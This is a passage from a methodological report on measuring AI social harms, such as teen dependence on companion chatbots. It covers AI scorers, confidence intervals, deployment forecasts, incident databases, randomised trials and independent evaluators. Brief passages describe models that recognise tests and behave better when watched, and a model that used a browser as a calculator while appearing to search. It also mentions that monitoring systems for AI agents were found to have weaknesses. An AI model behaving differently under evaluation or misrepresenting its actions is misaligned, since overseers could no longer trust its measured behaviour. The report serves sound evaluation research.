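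Self-assessment is still useful for choosing conversations to investigate, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But a scorer with the same error rates would greatly overestimate how common a rare harm is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The scorer would flag 78 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%. An investigator who reads the flagged conversations can discard the false alarms, but an automatically calculated failure rate still includes them.

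AI scorers may also make different tests look more alike than they are. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that whether two benchmarks both used an AI scorer was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether both named the same concept. The AI-scored benchmarks also asked for free-text answers, so the answer format may explain some of the similarity. Even so, if two tests of emotional dependence agree and both use AI scorers, the company should look for a third measure without an AI scorer, such as counsellors' ratings of whole conversations.

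### When a model recognises a test

Test conversations often look artificial. The user spells everything correctly, mentions no homework or television, and reaches a crisis by the third message. If a model detects this and behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the measured failure rate will be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". That assessment concerns much larger dangers than those of a companion app, but the same problem could affect any test of behaviour.

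The company could write each scenario twice, once in tidy prose and once with the typos and small talk of a real chat. If the chatbot fails 3% of the tidy conversations and 8% of the messy ones, the tidy test underestimates how often it fails in real use. This wouldn't prove that the chatbot had recognised the tidy conversations as tests, since messy text may simply be harder to interpret. The company could also keep the conversation identical and change one line in the chatbot's hidden instructions, so that it describes the user as either a real customer or part of an evaluation. A difference in failure rates would be strong evidence that the chatbot behaves differently in tests. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it behaves the same, because it may have recognised the test from the conversation itself and ignored the line.

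A model may also have seen the questions during training. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some items secret and comparing scores on secret and published items.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the limitations of AI benchmarks. The review is meant for policymakers and auditors, and covers criticism from many academic fields, including criticism of the ethics of deciding what to measure and by whose standards. Because it selected publications that criticise benchmarks, it can show what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are.

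Two reviews from 2025, both called *Measuring What Matters*, give frequencies that a validator can use. For the one on construct validity, Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an AI screening tool, and had 29 experts read those that remained. The experts accepted 445 papers, each introducing or substantially changing a benchmark for language models, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

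| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Used an AI scorer for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a disputed concept, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark developers define the concept, test only that concept, choose representative items, analyse the errors and justify the sample size.

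The figure of 16.0% is the most worrying, because a reader can't tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. The table is only a rough guide to tests of social harm, because most of the benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning, and the sample leaves out tests that companies never submitted to a conference. The experts' answers were also only moderately reliable, with an average kappa of 0.524 on 46 papers that two people reviewed.

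*Measuring What Matters*, the other review, by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, covers AI ethics and deals with social harm directly. They searched for computing papers that propose a way to measure whether an AI system follows an ethical principle, screened 1,618 and kept 257. From these they extracted 791 measures, and for each one they recorded which part of the system it examines, what could go wrong there and what harm might follow.

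About 90% of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Fairness accounts for 367 measures, while seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy, share 79. About 57% of the measures examine the model and 43% its output, but only 25% examine how people interact with the output (a measure can count in more than one category). Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures come with no guidance on what level should cause concern.

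These gaps matter for the companion chatbot because dependence develops between a person and a product. A company could count the notifications it sends after 10 pm, but the count is of little use until someone decides how many are too many and checks whether they reduce teenagers' sleep. The main search ended in August 2023, so the review has little information about measures designed for today's chatbots.

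There was also little agreement on which tests to use. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and note that evaluators had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024. They responded by running a standard set of five benchmarks on 24 models. Standardisation makes the results comparable, but it cannot show whether the results from BBQ, one of the five, measure bias.

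### Advice from Anthropic and CSET

Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover how to design, run and report a safety evaluation. Anthropic defines this as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and of how severe that harm would be, rather than of the model's capabilities. The user may ask for something harmful, such as a way to hurt themselves, or for something innocent that could still end badly, such as the right dose of a drug. In both cases the evaluator asks whether the model did the right thing given the request.

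The wellbeing guidance recommends testing with conversations in which the risk grows over several turns, covering a range of severity, and having clinical experts help with borderline cases. Evaluators should test the product that people use, because a model may behave differently in a consumer app than through a developer's interface. They should also say how their simulated users may differ from real ones.

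In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis argues that people should read a safety evaluation as they would read a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A sound finding that a drug slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells in a dish does not show that the drug would work on other lung cancers or in a patient. Similarly, a model's success at finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that it can help someone fix a failed experiment.

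Batalis does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations. An honest account of what one test measured shows researchers which test to run next. CSET's introductory guide, *AI Safety Evaluations*, draws a related distinction between tests of a model's output and studies of how a model affects what people do. Studies with people have their own difficulties. In one that the guide cites, on planning biological attacks, participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

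Developers and outside researchers agree on much. Anthropic, Bean and colleagues and Batalis would all reject a test with no clear definition, and both Anthropic and Bean and colleagues want evaluators to check automated scoring. They differ more on which harms a test of the model's replies can detect. Anthropic mainly asks about the reply to a given input, whereas Rismani and colleagues argue that harm often arises from interactions between the model, its users and the organisation around it. A test of replies may be enough to find racist jokes but not emotional dependence, which can grow even when every reply is kind and sensible. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of safety evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise conclude that benchmarks often fail to predict how a model behaves once it is in use.

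How companies use their results is also disputed. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results on dangerous capabilities show that a model is safe. The post is about biological and cyber threats, but the same complaint would apply to a company that published a 4% failure rate and called its chatbot safe for teenagers. Outside testing may help, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science and the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI work with.

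### A worked example with 500 conversations

Suppose the company runs 500 test conversations with the current version of its chatbot and another 500 with the next version. The current version fails 20 (4%) and the next fails 30 (6%). A headline could truthfully say that failures rose by half. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 0.0138

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 percentage points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.7 to 4.7 points. The data are compatible with a new version that is slightly safer and with one that fails more than twice as often, so the company can't conclude that the new version is worse or that the two are equally safe. If the company had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 1 point, this test would not justify the release.

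The way the company chose the conversations also affects the interval:

| Design, with failure rates of 4% and 6% | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 500 different scenarios for each version | −0.7 to 4.7 points |
| The same 500 scenarios for both versions | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| 50 scenarios for each version, each run 10 times | −4.3 to 8.3 points |

The second row assumes that both versions fail the same 15 scenarios, while the current version fails 5 others and the next version fails 15 others. The versions differ only on those 20 scenarios, and the standard error is √(20 − 10²/500)/500, or about 0.0089. Using the same scenarios removes much of the chance variation from which scenarios each version gets, and here that is enough to show that the next version did worse. If the two versions had failed almost entirely different scenarios, the interval would have been nearly as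 wide as in the first row. To calculate this standard error, the company needs to keep the result for every scenario as well as the totals.

In the third row, the company writes only a few scenarios and repeats them. Runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be if the runs were independent, so the 500 conversations give only about as much information as 91 independent ones.

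As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. If two versions of a chatbot failed in 4% and 6% of conversations, with 100 separate conversations per version, the interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 8 percentage points. With 1,000 per version, it would run from 0.1 to 3.9. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 6% would require about 1,900 conversations per version, using separate scenarios. A hundred items may be plenty to find out what kinds of mistake a chatbot makes, but they are far too few for this comparison.

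These intervals don't account for scoring errors. Suppose clinicians read all 50 conversations that the AI scorer marked as failures. They confirm 18 of the 20 for the current version but only 19 of the 30 for the next, because the next version uses the teenager's name more often and the scorer wrongly counted this as encouraging dependence. The failure rates would then be 3.6% and 3.8%, and most of the apparent rise would have come from scoring errors. The clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the conversations that passed, in case the scorer missed failures more often in one version than in the other.

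Even with a perfect scorer and 10,000 conversations, the test would measure only how often the chatbot gives bad replies to simulated teenagers. The 4% is a share of conversations, so the company can't compare it with its claim that fewer than 2% of users will become dependent. The company can still learn a lot by reading the failures. If one of the 30 shows the next version helping a girl hide her self-harm from her parents, the company should fix that before release, whatever the confidence interval.

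## Comparing assessments with harms that occur in use

The strongest check on an assessment is to record its result before a system is released and compare it with the harms that occur afterwards. Test scores are a poor substitute for this comparison. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

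The company with the companion chatbot claims that fewer than 2% of its teenage users will become dependent within six months. Before release, it should record this figure, the definition of dependence, the version of the app, and how and when it will measure the outcome. Otherwise it could look at the results and then pick a definition or date that makes the claim true. A regulator or a public registry could hold the record so that the company can't quietly edit it.

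The company should also record a simple forecast to compare with the assessment's, for example that teenagers will become dependent at the same rate as its adult users. If an expensive assessment is no more accurate than this, the company could have used the simple forecast and saved the money.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used nearly this procedure to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An AI scorer counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The same scorer then examined about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. The table gives four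 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violence or related crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for violence was exact, but the one for emotional reliance predicted a slight fall, and the rate instead rose to two and a half times its previous level. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

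The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favoured their method. Correcting it turned the method's small lead over the no-change assumption into a small deficit, though neither difference was statistically significant. The original figures are on record, so readers can see how much the correction mattered.

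The forecasts and the outcomes are both about the model's replies, so the study doesn't show how many people were harmed. The study also uses the same AI scorer for both, so neither count would include behaviour the scorer misses.

Outside assessors can make rough forecasts of this kind without a company's private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations that people had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. For the three most recent models tested, the predicted rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones. However, only OpenAI could check the predictions, because it holds the real conversations.

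### Predicting which products cause harm

A regulator needs to follow many products to learn whether a method reliably distinguishes harmful ones from harmless ones, because a single product provides only one comparison. Suppose the regulator assesses 1,000 products with the same method before release, then monitors them for a year and finds that 20 cause serious harm.

| | Caused serious harm | Did not | Total |
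|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before release | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The method flagged 16 of the 20 harmful products, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 58% to 92%, because there were only 20 harmful products. The method also correctly cleared 90% of the harmless products. But only 16 of the 114 flagged products (14%) turned out to be harmful, because there were so many harmless products that the 10% wrongly flagged far outnumbered the harmful ones.

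This percentage depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 products were harmful and the method made errors at the same rates, it would flag 160 harmful products and 80 harmless ones, so 67% of its flags would be correct. A developer who tests a method on notorious products will therefore get a much higher percentage than a regulator who uses it on the whole market.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. A flagged product is seven times as likely as the average product to cause serious harm, and an unflagged product has less than a 0.5% chance of doing so. The regulator could reasonably examine the 114 flagged products more closely, but banning them all would remove 98 harmless products. The method's overall accuracy of 89.8% is a poor measure of its value, since a method that cleared every product would be 98% accurate.

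The regulator also has to look equally hard for harm in every product. If it investigates only the flagged ones, it will find 16 harmful products, miss the other 4, and wrongly conclude that the method flags every harmful product.

### Vaccine reports as a model

Evidence of harm after release can come from incident reports, monitoring of how people use a product, or studies of users. Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody expected, but they overrepresent dramatic events. Vaccine safety is a good model for how to use them.

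In 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The trials found no statistically significant risk, but the package insert listed the illness as a possible side effect. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which anyone can report a suspected side effect, added a search term for it.

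Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, officials suspended its use because VAERS had received 15 reports of the illness. The reports alone could not show that the vaccine had caused these cases, because some infants would have fallen ill soon after vaccination anyway. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the normal rate at 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Researchers then ran a national study comparing infants with and without the illness, and found that the risk was higher from 3 to 14 days after vaccination. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

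This discovery changed how companies tested the next vaccines. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that the trials of two successors each included more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's. Neither trial found such a risk. Monitoring after release revealed a smaller risk of 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*. The trials could hardly have detected this smaller risk, because if half of 60,000 infants received the vaccine, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would cause only 0.3 extra cases.

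VAERS is only the first step. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of pneumococcal vaccines* points out that VAERS has no count of the doses given, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* notes that people fail to report many cases and report more when a vaccine is in the news. Researchers therefore use other data to test the suspicions that VAERS raises. *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020) describes one source, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which collects medical and vaccination records on about 10 million people a year.

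There are several public collections of AI incident reports, but no comparable records of how many teenagers use a particular chatbot and how they fare. Assessors can still use incident reports to improve their tests. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand. A developer who learns this from monitoring can start testing whether people can understand the code, as well as whether it runs.

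### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studies how AI harms children, using 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The incidents came from the OECD's incident monitor (1,143), the AIAAIC database (141) and the AI Incident Database (47).

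For each incident, Jiao and colleagues recorded the harm to the child, the harm to the wider population and the one failure most directly involved. Two team members coded the incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion (alpha) was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for types of failure. The team therefore treats its findings about failures as provisional.

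| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, product design or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faulty model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity and identity (475 incidents), mainly through sexualised images and sexual exploitation. Psychological harms came next (409), including 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use.

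At a school in Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had never used the app, so a study of its users would not have counted them. At an American school, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a technical failure but note that the school's procedure did not require a person to confirm the alarm first.

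The researchers conclude that model tests alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The study supports this insofar as such tests leave out some causes of harm. For example, a test of a model's replies doesn't examine whether a school checks an alarm before armed police respond. But the researchers did not collect benchmark scores for the systems involved, so their data can't show whether systems with better scores had fewer incidents. The paper's title suggests that benchmark results wrongly indicated that systems were safe, but the study did not test this.

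Tests of models might also have caught some of the 779 failures in the largest group. In one of them, Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. An evaluator posing as a 13-year-old could have discovered this before release. The 59% is therefore not the share of incidents that model tests are bound to miss.

To find out whether benchmarks predict harm to children, researchers would need each product's pre-release scores, including those of products with no reported incidents, and the number of children who used each one. They would also need a source of data other than incident reports for slow harms. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence rarely produces a single event that someone can report, so a companion app could make thousands of teenagers dependent without appearing in an incident database.

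### The MIT incident tracker

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of every incident in the AI Incident Database. Based on the incident reports, the model assigns one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 categories of harm. Ten of the categories come from an earlier list by CSET, and MIT added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

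MIT says that the language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that some ratings are probably wrong and that voluntary reporting biases the data. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The "negligible" level needs careful interpretation because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated.

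Like VAERS, the database can't be used on its own to calculate a rate. Suppose reports of psychological harm from companion apps rise from 20 one year to 40 the next, while the number of users triples. Reports per user have fallen by a third. If newspapers also became more interested in the subject, harm per user could have fallen further. MIT sensibly advises treating trends as indicative and checking them by other means.

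### Monitoring how people use a product

A company that monitors its own product knows how many users it has. It can count how many chat after midnight, or how many delete the app and reinstall it within a week. It can also examine a random sample of conversations, which will include ordinary ones that journalists would not report on.

The sample may still leave out the people who matter most for measuring harm. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A teenager who wants to hide a conversation about self-harm may well choose a temporary chat. People who stop using the app because it harmed them also disappear from the data.

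Logs don't record what happens outside the app. They may show that a girl chatted until two in the morning, but not that she fell asleep in class. The company could invite a random sample of users to answer a short monthly survey and, with their consent, link their answers to their logs. It should keep surveying people who stop using the app.

### Trials and long-term studies of users

Randomised trials can measure social harms directly. The trial by Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and newer trials have approached this problem in different ways.

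Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the 14-day group also reported seeing others in person more often.

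The result is good evidence that giving up AI can slightly reduce loneliness, but the trial has several weaknesses. About 14% of the 14-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, so the people remaining in the two groups may have differed. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates. Participants knew which group they were in and earned a bonus of $80 for giving up AI for 14 days or $5.71 for one day, so their expectations or the money may have influenced their answers. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused.

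Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot instead. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the larger of their two trials, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics.

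People with the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. The effect was strongest for a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off. For every 23 people given a warmer version rather than a colder one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers see this pattern as an early sign of dependence.

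One in 23 is about 4%, twice the limit in the company's claim, but the two figures measure different things. Kirk and colleagues found the pattern in 23% of all participants, and a participant could show it without having lost sleep or friends. They also detected no difference in emotional or social health between people who used warmer and colder versions. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment within a month, but not that the attachment caused harm in that time.

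These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who compared using AI with giving it up. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* doesn't contradict their findings either. That trial compared the companion app Replika with word games and found no significant difference in loneliness, but it had only 183 participants. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect of giving up AI was a third of that size.

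The Replika trial also gives a reason for caution about measuring dependence by continued use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

Studies that follow users for longer can detect slower changes, but more participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and only 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey about a year later. If 10% of those who returned (44 people) were dependent on the chatbot, the share of the original group could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the others were dependent, to 67%, if all of them were. The true figure would probably be well inside this range, but without more data, researchers can narrow it only by making assumptions about why people left. The study used a statistical correction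 that relies on such assumptions. An assessor can reduce the problem by paying people to return and by telephoning a random sample of those who don't.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose the company follows 3,000 users and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If the app harms a share p of its users, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

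(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no cases appear among 3,000 users, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, the app could harm about 1,000 teenagers if a million used it.

The rule assumes that the 3,000 people resemble later users and that the company would notice every case. If it would notice only half, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. The same arithmetic applies to model tests. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure must occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 100,000 conversations.

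For still rarer failures, a random sample is very inefficient. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a random test of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards, which helps only if the evaluator knows which conversations those are. If 1% of real conversations mention self-harm, for example, an evaluator could draw half the sample from them and half from the rest. To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator would multiply the rate in each half by that group's share of real conversations (1% and 99%) and add the results.

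### Slow and society-wide harms

A claim about what happens over six months takes at least six months to check, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Short trials can also miss effects that take time to develop. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for 14 days reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, but only at the follow-up.

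Early signs of harm can shorten the wait. After one month, the company could record which teenagers have tried and failed to cut down, and after six months, check whether they are more likely to have lost a friend. If they are, it can use failed attempts as a warning when it assesses the next version. It should repeat the check from time to time, because a sign that predicts harm from one version may not predict it from another.

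Even a well-run comparison of users with non-users can underestimate a harm that spreads from users to the people around them. Suppose 20% of the students at a school are lonely before a chatbot is introduced. A year later, 30% of its users are lonely, and so are 26% of the students who don't use it, because their friends now spend the evening talking to the chatbot. The comparison shows a difference of only 4 percentage points, even if the chatbot caused the entire rise of 10 points among users and 6 among non-users. Researchers could avoid this by comparing whole schools and choosing at random which ones get access first.

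There may be no such comparison for a harm that affects an entire country, such as a loss of trust in the news. Trust may also fall because of a war or a scandal. Researchers can then check only parts of the prediction, for instance by running an experiment on whether people believe AI-written false stories. The experiment would show whether one step towards the harm occurs, but not how much of the national decline AI caused.

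### When an assessment prevents the harm it predicted

A good assessment can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the regulator's method flags the same 114 products, and their makers fix every fault before release. The 16 flagged products that would have caused serious harm now cause none, while the 4 that the method missed, among the 886 it didn't flag, still do. Anyone who read the records of harm without knowing about the fixes would conclude that the method flagged the wrong products.

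Assessors can guard against this by recording a separate prediction for each decision the company might make. For the companion chatbot, they might predict that 4% of teenagers will become dependent if evening notifications stay on and 1% if the company turns them off. If the company turns them off and 1% become dependent, the second prediction was right and the first remains untested. If the assessors had recorded only the 4% prediction, someone might compare it with the observed 1% and decide that they had exaggerated.

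For milder harms, the company can test both predictions. It could turn off evening notifications for a randomly chosen half of its adult users and compare how well the two groups sleep. When the danger is serious, it would be wrong to leave some teenagers exposed just to see whether the assessors were right. But software updates often reach users in stages anyway, so the company can randomize the order and compare users who have the fix with those still waiting, without delaying it for anyone.

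## Reporting an assessment so that others can check it

Suppose the company has run its trial with teenagers and reports that "99% of those who completed our six-month study did not become dependent on the app." This is true, but readers can't tell how the company defined dependence or how many teenagers dropped out. A report that outsiders can check would include the details in this invented example.

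| What to report | The company's trial |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of UK users aged 13 to 17 become dependent within six months of signing up. |
| Definition | The cost definition, with all three parts written out. |
| Instrument | The full questionnaires for teenagers and parents, with the scoring rules. |
| Sampling | 1,200 teenagers joined and 1,080 finished. The team telephoned a random 60 of the 120 who left. |
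| Raters | Two school counsellors separately judged 50 unclear cases. |
| Agreement | They agreed on 46 of the 50 (kappa 0.75) before any discussion. |
| Result and uncertainty | 10 of the 1,080 who finished were dependent, and so were 6 of the 60 who had left. The estimate for everyone is 1.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.8%. |
| Failed tests | A formula based on app logs did not predict who became dependent. |
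| Departures from plan | The team planned to recruit 1,500 teenagers but ran out of time. |
| Who paid | The company, which saw the report 30 days before publication. |

The trial does not show that the rate of dependence is below 2% when the team includes the teenagers who left, who were more than ten times as likely to be dependent as those who finished. The claim seems to be confirmed only when the team leaves them out, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.7%.

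Tests that found nothing belong in the report because a team that tries enough analyses will eventually get a result it likes. If an app has no effect on anything and the team runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the team has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only that finding will take it far too seriously. Departures from the plan belong in the report too, because some of them could have produced the result. Changing a definition after the results came in could have done so, whereas recruiting too few teenagers only makes the estimate less precise.

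### What the government institutes recommend

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry for the international network of government AI institutes, gives similar advice for model tests. It recommends that evaluators state the question the test addresses, the kind of user it represents, and the model's version and settings. The kind of user matters because a test of ordinary use provides little evidence about people who rephrase a request hundreds of times to get round a refusal. If another AI model did the scoring, evaluators should also report its version, its instructions and how far people checked its work.

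ISED also calls for a confidence interval on almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Evaluators who compare models should also report an interval for the difference. If each model answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the intervals for 83% and 87% would still overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which is good evidence that the second model is better.

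Evaluators can't publish everything, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse it, and published test questions may end up in later models' training data. ISED suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The developer needs the exact prompts to fix the fault, a government institute may see them under controls, and the public can read how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with some made-up examples. The company with the companion chatbot could do the same with its test conversations. But a parent who reads only the public version can't check whether the conversations resemble her daughter's. She has to rely on someone who has seen them, so it matters who that person works for.

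### What independence adds

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluation by the developer's staff, contractors and independent outsiders. Outsiders have no stake in a good result, can respond quickly to new problems, and bring knowledge the developer may lack, such as how teenagers use an app at school.

Independent assessment removes only one cause of error. If three independent teams all measure users' dependence on an AI system by hours of use, they will all make the same error. A well-designed trial by the developer would be better evidence than the three teams' reports, provided the developer published the details.

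Evaluators also find it hard to be fully independent of a company that holds all the data. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that holding the data lets the leading developers largely control the evaluation process. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit this control. Under its conditions, a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control, and their funding should be secure enough to continue after an unflattering report.

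In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister, still at the company, offers him four times his salary halfway through the evaluation. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

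Rules can close most of these gaps, for instance by requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join the company. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions it, and disclosure doesn't remove that reason. Having a regulator choose the evaluator would help.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

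Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through the kind of interface that customers use. In an embedded assessment, the developer lets them work with its internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

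In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

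The table compares three of these arrangements. Their terms come from METR's November report on Anthropic, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and a further Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
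|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
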